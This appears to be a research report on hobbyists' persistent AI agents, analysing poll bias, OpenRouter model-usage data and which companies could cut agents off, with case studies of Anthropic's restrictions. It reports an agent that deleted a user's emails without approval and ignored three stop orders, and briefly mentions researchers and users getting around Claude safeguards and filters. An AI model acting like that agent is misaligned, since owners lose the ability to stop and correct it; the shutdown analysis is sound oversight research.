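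The poll gets 300 answers, and 210 of them, or 70 per cent, are from people with a local model. The answers are truthful and counted correctly, but only 10 per cent of all owners have a local model.

Most of the error comes from who reads the forum. Someone who only uses Claude has little reason to visit a site about running models at home. People who are proud of their set-up are also more likely to answer, which adds a little more error.

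A larger poll wouldn't correct this error, because the margin of error only covers chance variation among people who might have answered. With 300 answers, the usual margin is about 5 percentage points, which would suggest a true figure between 65 and 75 per cent. With 30,000 answers, the margin would shrink to half a point, but it would still be centred on the same wrong number.

As with the internet scans, the result could be corrected if one knew how much more likely local users were to answer:

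true odds = odds in the poll ÷ relative chance of answering

The odds are the number of local users for each hosted-only user. In the example, 210 to 90 gives odds of 2.33. A local user had a 2.1 per cent chance of being in the poll and a hosted-only user had a 0.1 per cent chance, so local users were 21 times as likely to be in it. Dividing 2.33 by 21 gives 0.11, or about one local user for every nine hosted-only users.

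| Relative chance of answering | True local share if the poll shows 70% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 21 | 10% |
| 50 | 4% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for agent owners. A value of 2 seems too low for a forum devoted to local models, but anything from 5 to 50 is plausible, so a result of 70 per cent there would be very weak evidence about owners in general.

Counting posts instead of poll answers makes the problem worse. In deployn's 2024 survey, 44 per cent of respondents had never posted or commented on r/selfhosted, and only 3 per cent did so frequently. A count of posts therefore leaves out nearly half of even those keen enough to answer a survey, and gives heavy weight to the few who post most.

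The bias can also favour hosted models. In a poll of Hostinger's OpenClaw customers, for example, almost no one would report running a local model. The OpenClaw or Hermes Agent user forums would be better places to ask, since members could have any kind of set-up. However, people whose agents run without trouble may rarely visit them.

A badly worded question could produce confusing answers even from a well-chosen group. A bookshop owner in Nous Research's collection has one Hermes agent for customers on Oracle's cloud and another for staff on a cheap PC. Both use hosted open-weight models, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, for less than $10 a month in total. Another business uses Hermes to prepare the background for each customer enquiry, then hands the conversation to Gemma 4, which runs locally. Neither business could give a clear answer to "Do you run your agent locally?" For each agent,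 a useful poll would ask one question about the host machine and another about which model the agent used most in the past week.

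## What model-router data show about the models used

OpenRouter, a model router, handles agents' requests directly, so its data don't depend on what owners report, as a poll's do. It publishes the total tokens it passes on for OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, along with the models each program used most. In November 2026, most of those tokens went to cheap open-weight models, and none of OpenClaw's ten most-used models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

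### How OpenRouter identifies an agent program

A request to OpenRouter can include an HTTP-Referer header, which gives the web address of the program that sent the request. OpenRouter's *App attribution* explains that this address identifies the program in the rankings, and that a program that doesn't send one gets no page there. Developers can hide a new program from the rankings, but the setting has no effect on a program that OpenRouter already lists, so an ordinary owner can't use it to hide OpenClaw's traffic.

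OpenClaw adds the header itself, so a modified copy that leaves it out or sends a different address doesn't count as OpenClaw. The totals also combine hobbyists with businesses.

The public pages don't give the number of owners or agents, and they can't show whether a request came from a Mac mini or a VPS.

### OpenClaw's models in November 2026

On 23 November 2026, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* listed a total of 14 trillion tokens across 498 models. The numbers after some DeepSeek names are version dates, so "1017" means 17 October.

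| Model | Developer | Tokens | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | 6.72 trillion | 48% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 1.16 trillion | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 1.09 trillion | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 1.04 trillion | 7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 674 billion | 5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 300 billion | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek | 299 billion | 2% |
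| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 228 billion | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 | DeepSeek | 217 billion | 2% |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 165 billion | 1% |
| The other 488 models | | 2.1 trillion | 15% |

The top ten together processed about 85 per cent of the tokens. Chinese companies developed all of them except Nemotron. Claude or GPT models may be among the other 488, but none of those can have processed more than about 1 per cent.

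The ranking covers the previous 30 days, according to OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw*. The total of 14 trillion tokens has no stated period, but it must cover roughly the same one. A day later, OpenRouter put OpenClaw's daily use at 488 billion tokens, which would make 14.6 trillion in 30 days. Hermes Agent's total also fell from 56.8 trillion to 52.9 trillion between 18 and 24 November, which couldn't happen if it were an all-time total.

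Not every token reflects an owner's choice of model. OpenClaw has an "auto" setting that lets OpenRouter choose a model for each request.

### Open-weight models in other people's data centres

StepFun published the weights of Step 5 Preview on 15 October, according to IT之家's *阶跃 Step 5 Preview 大模型权重开放，支持 100 万 token 上下文窗口*. MiniMax M3's weights are on Hugging Face, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) links to that model's weights, and the hosting company Doubleword lists the October version in *Open-weight models, wholesale prices*. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, GLM 5.3 and the April version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, seven of the top ten models are open-weight, and they account for about 70 per cent of OpenClaw's tokens. The other three are closely related to these models and are probably open-weight too.

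An agent that reaches these models through OpenRouter is using hosted copies. Few owners could run the most popular ones at home. Step 5 Preview has 600 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion, so at 4 bits their weights would take 300 GB and 276 GB, more than twice the memory of the most expensive MacBook Pro.

Some descriptions of OpenClaw don't distinguish between running the agent locally and running the model locally. OpenRouter introduces its ranking by describing OpenClaw as an agent that "runs locally on your computer", but this is true at most of the agent program, not the model. In January OpenClaw added free access to Kimi K2.5 through a login. NDTV's *OpenClaw Rolls Out Support For Models Competing With Google Deepmind, OpenAI* (2026) reported that developers could now run such models "directly on their own computers", but the login only connects the agent to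 a hosted model.

On OpenRouter, 29 companies offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They include Alibaba, Baidu, DigitalOcean and Google, so some agents may be using a Chinese model in a Google data centre. OpenRouter normally picks the company for each request and switches to another if the first one fails. Owners can choose the company, but those who don't may never know which one processed their messages.

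### How free models distort the ranking

In early 2026 OpenRouter's *stepfun* (2026) listed a free and a paid version of Step 3.5 Flash, an earlier StepFun model. The paid version cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. The free version had processed 408 billion tokens and the paid one 14.8 billion. About 96 per cent of the use was free, even though the paid version was one of the cheapest models available.

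StepFun advertised the free version of Step 3.5 Flash in its *Pricing Details* and invited readers to upgrade their agents to it. By 5 March, Step 3.5 Flash was the most-used model on OpenClaw, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】階躍星辰Step 3.5 Flash全面開源，衝上OpenClaw榜首* (2026). The third most-used model, Trinity Large Preview, was also free.

It is less clear what owners paid for Step 5 Preview, the November leader. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) gives a list price of $1.00 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens. Many hosts charge $0.30 and $1.20 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and some charge much less. Vantage also tracks the number of tokens StepFun's models process each day for all OpenRouter customers, which changes abruptly.

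| Date in 2026 | StepFun's tokens that day |
|---|---|
| 1 October | 0.7 billion |
| 14 October | 3,740 billion |
| 18 October | 2.7 billion |
| 5 November | 1,220 billion |
| 21 November | 168 billion |
| 24 November | 483 billion |
| 27 November | 1.4 billion |

Free offers starting and ending, service interruptions or gaps in Vantage's data could explain the jumps, since thousands of owners don't all change their minds about a model in the same few days. Vantage's revenue figures can't show which explanation is right because they are estimates based on observed prices and an assumed mix of models. In early November they came to about 90 cents per million tokens. At that rate, OpenClaw's users would have spent about $6 million in a month on a preview model that cost more than its rivals. It seems more likely that many of them paid much less or nothing.

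NVIDIA also offers the same model, Step 5 Preview, through a free service. Its *Stepfun ai* (2026) reports 22 million requests in 30 days, none of which OpenRouter would count.

The 30-day window also hides how quickly the model was losing users. On 21 November, StepFun's traffic from all OpenRouter customers was only about a third of OpenClaw's typical daily use. On 23 November, Step 5 Preview still accounted for 48 per cent of OpenClaw's 30-day total because it had been used heavily earlier in the month.

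Cheap models still lead when Step 5 Preview is excluded. The other nine models in the top ten account for 71 per cent of OpenClaw's remaining tokens, and DeepSeek is the largest developer, with 36 per cent.

Discounts can affect the ranking too. In November, six companies advertised price cuts of 20 to 51 per cent on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. MiniMax M3, tenth in OpenClaw's ranking, launched in June with a limited-time offer of $0.30 and $1.20, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax M3 debuts eclipsing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

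Some free models are anonymous. The developer of one, Ox Alpha, didn't reveal its own name when the model appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August for a trial of about a week. International Business Times' *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* reports that Hermes Agent was among the programs that sent it billions of tokens. That is little compared with Hermes Agent's monthly total, but it means some owners let an unidentified company read whatever their agents sent.

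### How quickly the leading model changes

Hermes Agent uses far more tokens than OpenClaw, and its mix of models is different. OpenRouter's *Hermes Agent* listed 56.8 trillion tokens in total on 18 November. The two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 39 per cent of that, while Step 5 Preview had only 5 per cent. Two closed models were in the top ten, with about 5 per cent of the total between them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was eighth with 1.75 trillion tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 was tenth with 1.32 trillion.

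Earlier rankings come from news articles and other websites, so they are less reliable than OpenRouter's own pages. For example, Periodista Digital's *OpenClaw anuncia acceso gratuito a Kimi K2.5* (2026) reads like an advertisement for Kimi. The May ranking comes from SuanNi's *Hermes Agent Overtakes OpenClaw to Lead Global Token Consumption*.

| Date in 2026 | Agent program | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
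| 12 February | OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 |
| 5 March | OpenClaw | Step 3.5 Flash, MiniMax M2.5, Trinity Large Preview |
| May | Hermes Agent | MiMo-V2-Pro, MiniMax M2.7, Nemotron 3 Super |
| 18 November | Hermes Agent | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Solar Mini 4 |
| 23 November | OpenClaw | Step 5 Preview, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 |

None of the models that led in February, March or May was in either program's top ten in November. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fifth on OpenClaw in March, so closed models have lost ground there since the spring, at least among owners who use OpenRouter.

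Hermes Agent has also overtaken OpenClaw in token use. On 26 May, OpenRouter showed 9.9 trillion tokens for Hermes Agent and 6.25 trillion for OpenClaw (Captain Jack Smith, 2026, *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?*). By November both totals had grown, and Hermes Agent's was about four times OpenClaw's.

Recommendations in setup menus don't seem to have much influence on which models people use, and price and free offers appear to matter more. In late April, Hermes Agent's list of OpenRouter models marked Kimi K2.6 as "recommended" and put Claude Opus 4.7 next (Nous Research, 2026). Neither was among the five models that SuanNi listed as the most used in May.

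A ranking can go out of date within days. StepFun has already replaced Step 5 Preview with Step 5, according to *StepFun выпустила ИИ-модель Step 5 с 600 млрд параметров* (3 December 2026). StepFun has promised to release the new model's weights but hasn't yet, so an owner who moves from the preview to Step 5 switches from an open-weight model to a closed one, perhaps without noticing.

### Few tokens can cost a lot of money

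In April Willison compared list prices and found that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 and $25, or 36 times as much for input and 89 times as much for output.

CodeSOTA's *Hermes Agent* estimated that the program's users spent $3.15 million over 30 days in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was the largest single expense at $1.12 million, or 36 per cent of the total, although it processed only 106 billion of the 1.96 trillion tokens, or 5 per cent.

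Those dollar amounts are probably much too high. CodeSOTA's figure for Claude matches input and output prices of $5 and $25 only if 28 per cent of the tokens were output, and CodeSOTA confirms that split in *Hermes Agent* (2026). In Zheng and colleagues' tests of agent programs, output was at most 5 per cent of the tokens, and caching made most of the input cheaper. But the mistake inflates the spending figure for every model, so Claude's share may still be about right.

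The November figures give a similar result. The calculation below assumes that 2 per cent of tokens are output, that there are no caching discounts, and that Opus 5.5 costs the same as Opus 4.7 did in April. For DeepSeek it uses the common list price of $0.30 and $1.20.

| Hermes Agent, 30 days to 18 November | Tokens | Share of tokens | Average price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both versions | 21.9 trillion | 39% | $0.32 | $7.0 million |
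| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.3 trillion | 2% | $5.40 | $7.1 million |

Claude costs slightly more in total even though DeepSeek processes 17 times as many tokens. Caching would reduce both bills, probably DeepSeek's more, because several hosts charge only $0.006 per million cached input tokens, a fiftieth of the usual price.

Closed models could account for most of the spending even on OpenClaw, where none is in the top ten. If they made up a third of the tokens outside the top ten, or 5 per cent of the total, their 0.7 trillion tokens would cost $3.8 million at Claude's price. If Step 5 Preview was free, the remaining paid tokens, about 6.6 trillion, would cost $2.1 million at DeepSeek's list price.

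The same split between tokens and money appears across OpenRouter as a whole. Asplund (2026) estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open-weight models grew from a small fraction of usage in March to more than half by July, while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent. This is only indirect evidence about persistent agents because, judging by Vantage's figures, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent together made up about 6 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late November.

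### What the router can't see

Hermes Agent can connect to models without OpenRouter, although CodeSOTA wrongly claims that every request goes through it. Nous Research's *LLM and Model Providers* lists many other connections. An owner can log in with a ChatGPT or Nous Research subscription, use an Anthropic API key, or run a local model with Ollama. A Claude subscription also works, although Anthropic has changed its terms and now requires extra usage credits. OpenRouter has no record of requests sent through these other connections.

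Closed models probably make up a larger share of the missing traffic than of the traffic OpenRouter counts. Someone who only wants Claude or GPT can buy access directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and a flat subscription may cost much less than paying per token. A router is more useful to people who compare prices or switch models often, and they are the most likely to try a cheap Chinese model.

Direct connections to model providers appear to be common, but there are no figures on how many agents use them. OpenClaw's developers set a slower timer for certain Anthropic logins, which suggests that people use those logins, and Cadwell, the glassware seller, pays Anthropic and OpenAI directly.

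Some open-weight traffic is also missing from OpenRouter's data, because OpenClaw's own logins for Kimi and MiniMax bypass OpenRouter and owners can buy access directly from DeepSeek. Closed models are probably still undercounted, but nobody knows by how much.

The OpenClaw foundation says people create 4.5 million agents each week. If one week's agents all stayed on, their default timers alone would use about 2.2 trillion tokens a day, assuming 10,000 tokens each time a timer goes off. That is more than four times OpenClaw's daily total on OpenRouter, so most of those agents must be inactive, use far fewer tokens or get their models another way.

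It is also unclear how many agents produce the traffic that OpenRouter counts. CodeSOTA recorded 422.4 million requests from Hermes Agent in the 30 days to 24 August, or about 14 million a day, with an average of about 98,000 tokens per request. That daily total could come from 140,000 agents making 100 requests each or 14,000 making 1,000 each.

### Frontier APIs or cheap open-weight models?

For both agent programs, most tokens that pass through OpenRouter clearly go to cheap hosted open-weight models, whether or not Step 5 Preview is counted. Frontier APIs could still account for most of the spending.

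The top ten models, probably all open-weight, processed 11.9 trillion of OpenClaw's tokens on OpenRouter in the month, and closed models processed at most the remaining 2.1 trillion. OpenRouter's data don't cover all of OpenClaw's traffic. For closed models to match open-weight ones overall, the rest of the traffic would have to include about 10 trillion or more extra closed-model tokens compared with open-weight ones.

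An agent that makes 100 requests a day, each of Hermes Agent's average length, uses about 10 million tokens a day, or 300 million a month. About 33,000 such agents using Claude or GPT directly would close the gap, or about 330,000 at a tenth of that use. Either number is possible, since scans found about 63,000 OpenClaw installations in March and missed nearly all home computers.

Cheap open-weight models may well process most of the tokens that hobbyists' agents use, but the router data can't prove it. The data are even weaker evidence of what most owners choose, because heavy users account for far more of the tokens than light ones.

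## Who could shut these agents off, and what past cut-offs show

Most hobbyists' agents depend on at least one company that could stop them. Each of these companies can easily cut off a single customer whose agent it knows about. Stopping every agent of a certain kind is much harder, and how hard it is depends more on which model the agents use than on the machine they run on.

### What each company can see and stop

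| Company | What it can see | What else it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | The full context of every request, and the paying account | The owner's other uses of that account |
| Model router | Requests, the chosen model and often the agent program's name | Other programs on the same account |
| Hosting company | The account, the server's connections and, technically, its disk | Everything else on the server, such as a website |
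| Internet provider | Which addresses a household contacts, when, and how much data it sends | Every device in the household |
| Messaging platform | The agent's chat account and, on some platforms, its messages | The owner's usual way of giving orders |

Once a company knows which account to close, it can probably do so within minutes. A managed host that runs the agent program and also resells access to the model has two of these roles.

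Model companies have the clearest view of these agents because each request contains the agent program's instructions and whatever files or emails the agent has just read. Anthropic stores prompts and replies for one of its models, Claude Fable 5, for 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests, according to *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* by Vercel, a cloud company that runs a model router.

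A router passes the same text on to the model and can recognise agent programs that identify themselves, as OpenRouter does with OpenClaw.

A hosting company can switch off a VPS without knowing what is on it. The disk holds the agent's credentials and transcripts, but the owner may have encrypted them, and contracts and privacy law usually prevent a host from reading customers' disks without a good reason.

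An internet provider sees much less because encryption hides the content of the requests. It may know only that a household often connects to Anthropic's servers, and someone using the Claude app on a phone creates the same kind of connection.

A messaging platform has the least control over the agent itself. If Telegram closed the account an owner uses to talk to an agent, the agent program would keep running and its timer would still start new turns. The owner might still reach it through OpenClaw's own phone and Mac apps, which Gruber and Hilgert describe, but an owner who had never set those up would have to go to the host machine.

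Chat messages can fail to stop an agent even when the chat platform works. In February an OpenClaw owner, Summer Yue, asked her agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. It began deleting them without asking. Willison (2026) reproduces her account, in which she ordered the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it kept going, and she ran to her Mac mini. She explained that because her inbox was so large, the agent program had compacted the conversation, replacing older messages with a summary, and her instruction to wait was lost.

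OpenClaw can also hold risky actions until the owner approves them, according to Gruber and Hilgert. That control is part of the agent program, so it doesn't depend on an instruction staying in the model's context.

### Which setups depend on which companies

The table below shows who could stop an agent, at least until its owner finds another supplier.

| Setup | Who could stop one known agent | Who could stop all agents of this kind |
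|---|---|---|
| Home computer, local model | Nobody outside, though an internet provider could take it offline | Nobody |
| Home computer, hosted open-weight model | The router or the company running the model | Only all the companies that sell the model, acting together |
| Home computer, hosted closed model | The developer or a licensed seller | The developer |
| VPS, model on the owner's PC at home | The hosting company | Only all hosting companies together |
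| VPS, hosted open-weight model | The hosting company, the router or the company running the model | All hosting companies, or all sellers of the model |
| VPS, hosted closed model | The hosting company, the developer or a licensed seller | The developer |
| Managed hosting | The managed host or the model's supplier | The managed host, for its own customers |

An agent on a home computer with a local model still needs electricity and, for most tasks, an internet connection. If the connection fails, the agent can still sort files or summarise saved documents, but it can't send email or look anything up online. The owner can stop it by turning off the computer.

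Someone who wants to stop a particular agent first has to find a company that serves it. If an agent floods a website with requests from a VPS, the website's operator can look up the IP address and complain to the hosting company, which knows who rents the server. If the agent runs at home, the same search leads to an internet provider, and several households may share the address.

The website's operator cannot tell which company supplies the model in either case. The model company may notice harmful instructions in the context long before anyone complains, but it may not know which website the agent is flooding. Either kind of company could miss an agent that the other would find easily.

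### One seller, many sellers or none

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud services, but only with Anthropic's agreement. If Anthropic withdraws a model, it disappears from all three.

No single company can shut off a hosted open-weight model. Twenty-nine companies, some American and some Chinese, offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter. DeepSeek could close its own service, but it couldn't recall the copies that other companies have already downloaded.

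If each of the 29 companies independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a request to stop selling the model, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 5 per cent (0.9 to the power of 29). If Anthropic were as likely to agree to stop selling one of its own models, the chance would be 90 per cent.

The companies' decisions wouldn't be independent, because one order from the American government could bind all the American sellers and OpenRouter. An owner who reaches every model through OpenRouter depends on that one company, but could open an account elsewhere. A worldwide shutdown would need governments to cooperate, including those of the United States and China.

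With a local model there is no seller to ask. The owner has the file, and the developer can't disable it.

A Mac mini at home adds much less independence than many people assume, because it replaces only the hosting company. The agent that the glassware seller Tyler Cadwell runs from his car would still lose its models if Anthropic and OpenAI closed his accounts, as it would on a rented server. The Mac does let him keep his files and the agent's memory, and it is harder to find in an internet scan.

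### How Anthropic restricted Claude subscriptions

The best-documented cut-off of personal agents began on Friday 3 April 2026, when Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's coding program Claude Code, announced on X that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover agent programs from other developers. The change took effect at noon the next day in California, starting with OpenClaw, so owners had less than 24 hours' notice. Owners scrambled to adapt over the weekend, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026).

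Anthropic still let OpenClaw owners use Claude if they paid per token through its API or bought "extra usage" on top of their subscription. A customer with a Team plan posted the company's email to subscribers on Hacker News, in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*. Anthropic offered this customer a one-time credit of $200 and up to 30 per cent off usage bought in advance.

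The company gave capacity as its reason, writing that these tools "put an outsized strain on our systems". Money was clearly also part of the problem. Some subscribers paid $20 to $200 a month while their agents used hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of tokens, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026). Programs such as OpenClaw also cost more to serve because they made poor use of caching.

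The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times as high, which would mean up to $1,000 a month for someone on the $20 plan. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, that would have paid for more than 300 bug fixes with Claude Opus 4.7, so only very heavy users would face such an increase. Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers, but he had already joined OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

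Anthropic soon changed its mind twice. In May it announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for agents and other automated use, starting on 15 June. Many subscribers saw this as another cut. One company founder asked his followers to guess how long $20 would last. At Zheng and colleagues' price for Opus 4.7, it would pay for about six bug fixes.

On 15 June Anthropic paused that plan. It wrote in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits". OpenClaw's guide to using Claude, *Anthropic*, still described the same arrangement in November. Hermes Agent's documentation instead mentions a requirement to buy extra usage, but it may be out of date.

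Owners have no guarantee that they can keep running agents on a Claude subscription. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids other developers from sending requests through customers' subscription logins, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without notice. OpenClaw can avoid handling the login by starting Anthropic's Claude Code program on the host machine, but OpenClaw's guide warns that Anthropic can change the billing without any update to OpenClaw.

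### What owners did next

Nobody seems to have published a count of the owners who left Claude in April, so the evidence is mostly what people said they would do. One person in the Hacker News thread wrote that he wouldn't mind giving his $200 a month to OpenAI instead. After the May announcement, people replying to an Anthropic product manager claimed to be switching to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). OpenAI encouraged them by offering new business customers two free months.

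In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst describes switching his own agent from Claude to Kimi K2.5 through OpenRouter, which cut his costs to about a twentieth. He thought a simple personal assistant didn't need as strong a model as Claude, but he kept his Claude subscription for serious coding. He had also considered running a model on his own RTX 3090, but the card had a memory fault.

OpenRouter's rankings can't fill this gap. Claude has dropped out of OpenClaw's top ten there since March, but requests made with a Claude subscription never passed through OpenRouter, so losing them couldn't lower Claude's total there. Some owners may have raised that total by starting to pay for Claude per token.

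Only Anthropic could measure the shift properly, by counting how many accounts that used OpenClaw in March were still using Claude in May and checking how they paid.

Anthropic also once suspended Steinberger's account for "suspicious" activity, according to dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*. Anthropic restored it a few hours later, after his complaint spread widely on X. An ordinary owner whose account was closed by mistake might wait much longer, because few people would notice the complaint.

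### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June was closer to an emergency. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The government cited national security, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

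The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested several weaker models and said they could find the same ones. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

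The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

Willison timed the cut-off with a program that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. He then got an error message with an instruction to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

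Other companies also had to stop selling the model. Vercel announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it had suspended the model for all users of its router and didn't know whether it would return. Anthropic also had to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft later. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the government had relaxed the controls. Anthropic's own customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

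Some agents did stop working when Fable 5 became unavailable. GitLab's incident report *2026-06-13* (2026) describes errors in the company's coding agent service. Engineers had to remove the model from the system, and users had to choose another one by hand. A personal agent with Fable 5 as its only model would presumably have failed in the same way.

There is hardly any evidence about personal agents themselves. During the suspension, a vendor wrote on its blog, Remote OpenClaw, that most OpenClaw setups ran well on the remaining Claude models. The vendor had an interest in reassuring customers, but the claim is plausible because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few owners can have come to depend on it.

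### Why an emergency could go differently

Anthropic's April restriction was a commercial decision. The company wanted agent owners to pay more, so it left them a way to keep using Claude. The restriction shows that a model company can change the terms for a whole class of agents within a day. Because Claude remained available, we can't tell from this case how many agents would stop if it were unavailable at any price.

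The Fable 5 suspension followed a security order, and access ended within hours. But the suspension affected only one new model, and the same company offered a good substitute. Nobody was trying to stop personal agents, so nobody tried to prevent their owners from switching models.

If several governments acted together, owners would have far fewer alternatives than they had in April or June. Many owners might also turn off their agents if they believed them to be dangerous. Both would make a shutdown more effective than these two cases suggest. But companies might hesitate longer over an order that affected all their models and most of their income. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order but obeyed it the same evening, when it stood to lose only its newest models.

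There seems to be no well-documented case of a hosting company or messaging platform shutting off personal agents as a class. Hosts can switch off servers, but it is unknown how quickly they could identify the thousands that run OpenClaw. An internet scan of their own networks would find only the exposed ones.

### Telling agents apart from other customers

A model company may have trouble recognising personal agents. It can look for an agent program's standard instructions in the context, but a hobbyist can rewrite those for ordinary reasons. It can also look for requests that arrive every 30 minutes day and night, but a business's customer-service system may also run at all hours.

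Anthropic filtered OpenClaw inconsistently in April. Steinberger, who posts on Hacker News as steipete, wrote that Anthropic had publicly allowed one way of connecting OpenClaw to Claude, yet its filter still blocked parts of OpenClaw's instructions. He also said Anthropic seemed to have changed the filter after some people got around it. His account is one-sided, but it suggests that Anthropic could recognise many of these agents but had trouble applying its own rule.

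Even an accurate filter can block more ordinary customers than agents. A hypothetical model company has 10 million accounts, of which 100,000 (1 per cent) run a personal agent. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other accounts would flag 95,000 agents and 198,000 ordinary customers.

| | Accounts | Flagged by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| With a personal agent | 100,000 | 95,000 |
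| Without one | 9,900,000 | 198,000 |

About two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to customers without an agent. A company might accept that error rate for an hour in a serious emergency, but probably not as a routine policy.

Restoring Fable 5 involved a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. Anthropic first trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so wrongly flagged customers still get an answer.

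A company can reduce such mistakes by cutting off a whole model or payment method instead of trying to identify agents. That is simpler and faster, but it affects everyone who uses the model or pays that way, including many who do nothing risky. A small business whose agent answers customers' emails, for example, would lose orders if the agent stopped without warning.

### How much switching weakens a cut-off

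OpenClaw works with models from many companies, some of which sell subscriptions that cover agents. If one company cuts off an agent, the agent stops only until its owner chooses another model, or keeps running if it already has a fallback.

Some agents don't switch automatically. If an owner has chosen to reach Claude through Claude Code and that program can't run, OpenClaw reports a failure instead of silently switching to paid API access, according to its guide. The agent then stays idle until someone notices, which could take minutes if its owner uses it all day or weeks if they have forgotten about it.

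A replacement may also be weaker. A rough formula combines both effects:

share of work lost = s × [(1 − r) + r × (1 − q)]

Here s is the share of all agents' work that depends on the company, r is the share of that work that owners move to another model, and q is the quality of the replacement compared with the original. Suppose 40 per cent of the work depends on one company and owners move 80 per cent of that work to a new model. If the new model succeeds 79 per cent as often as the old one, the loss is 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.21), or about 15 per cent of all agents' work.

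In the first hour, when almost nobody has switched, the loss is close to 40 per cent. A cut-off is therefore much more useful for gaining time than for stopping agents permanently.

The 79 per cent figure compares Qwen 3.6-flash with Claude Opus 4.7 in Zheng and colleagues' bug-fixing tests. The gap widens on longer jobs. If all five fixes in a job must succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finishing is the single-fix success rate to the fifth power.

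| Model | One fix | Five fixes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 61% | 8% |

An agent switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to Qwen 3.6-flash, which is close to what a good graphics card can run at home, would finish less than a third as many of these jobs. The hardest work, including the kind of hacking that worried the American government, often takes many steps in a row. A forced move to a weaker model could therefore make an agent much less capable without stopping it.

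That argument fails if the replacement is just as good, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is in the table. Newer closed models, which this test doesn't include, are stronger than Opus 4.7, so the best of them may still be hard to replace.

Many owners would not need a replacement. Closed models handled at most 15 per cent of OpenClaw's tokens on OpenRouter in November, so most of that traffic could continue even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withdrew their models.
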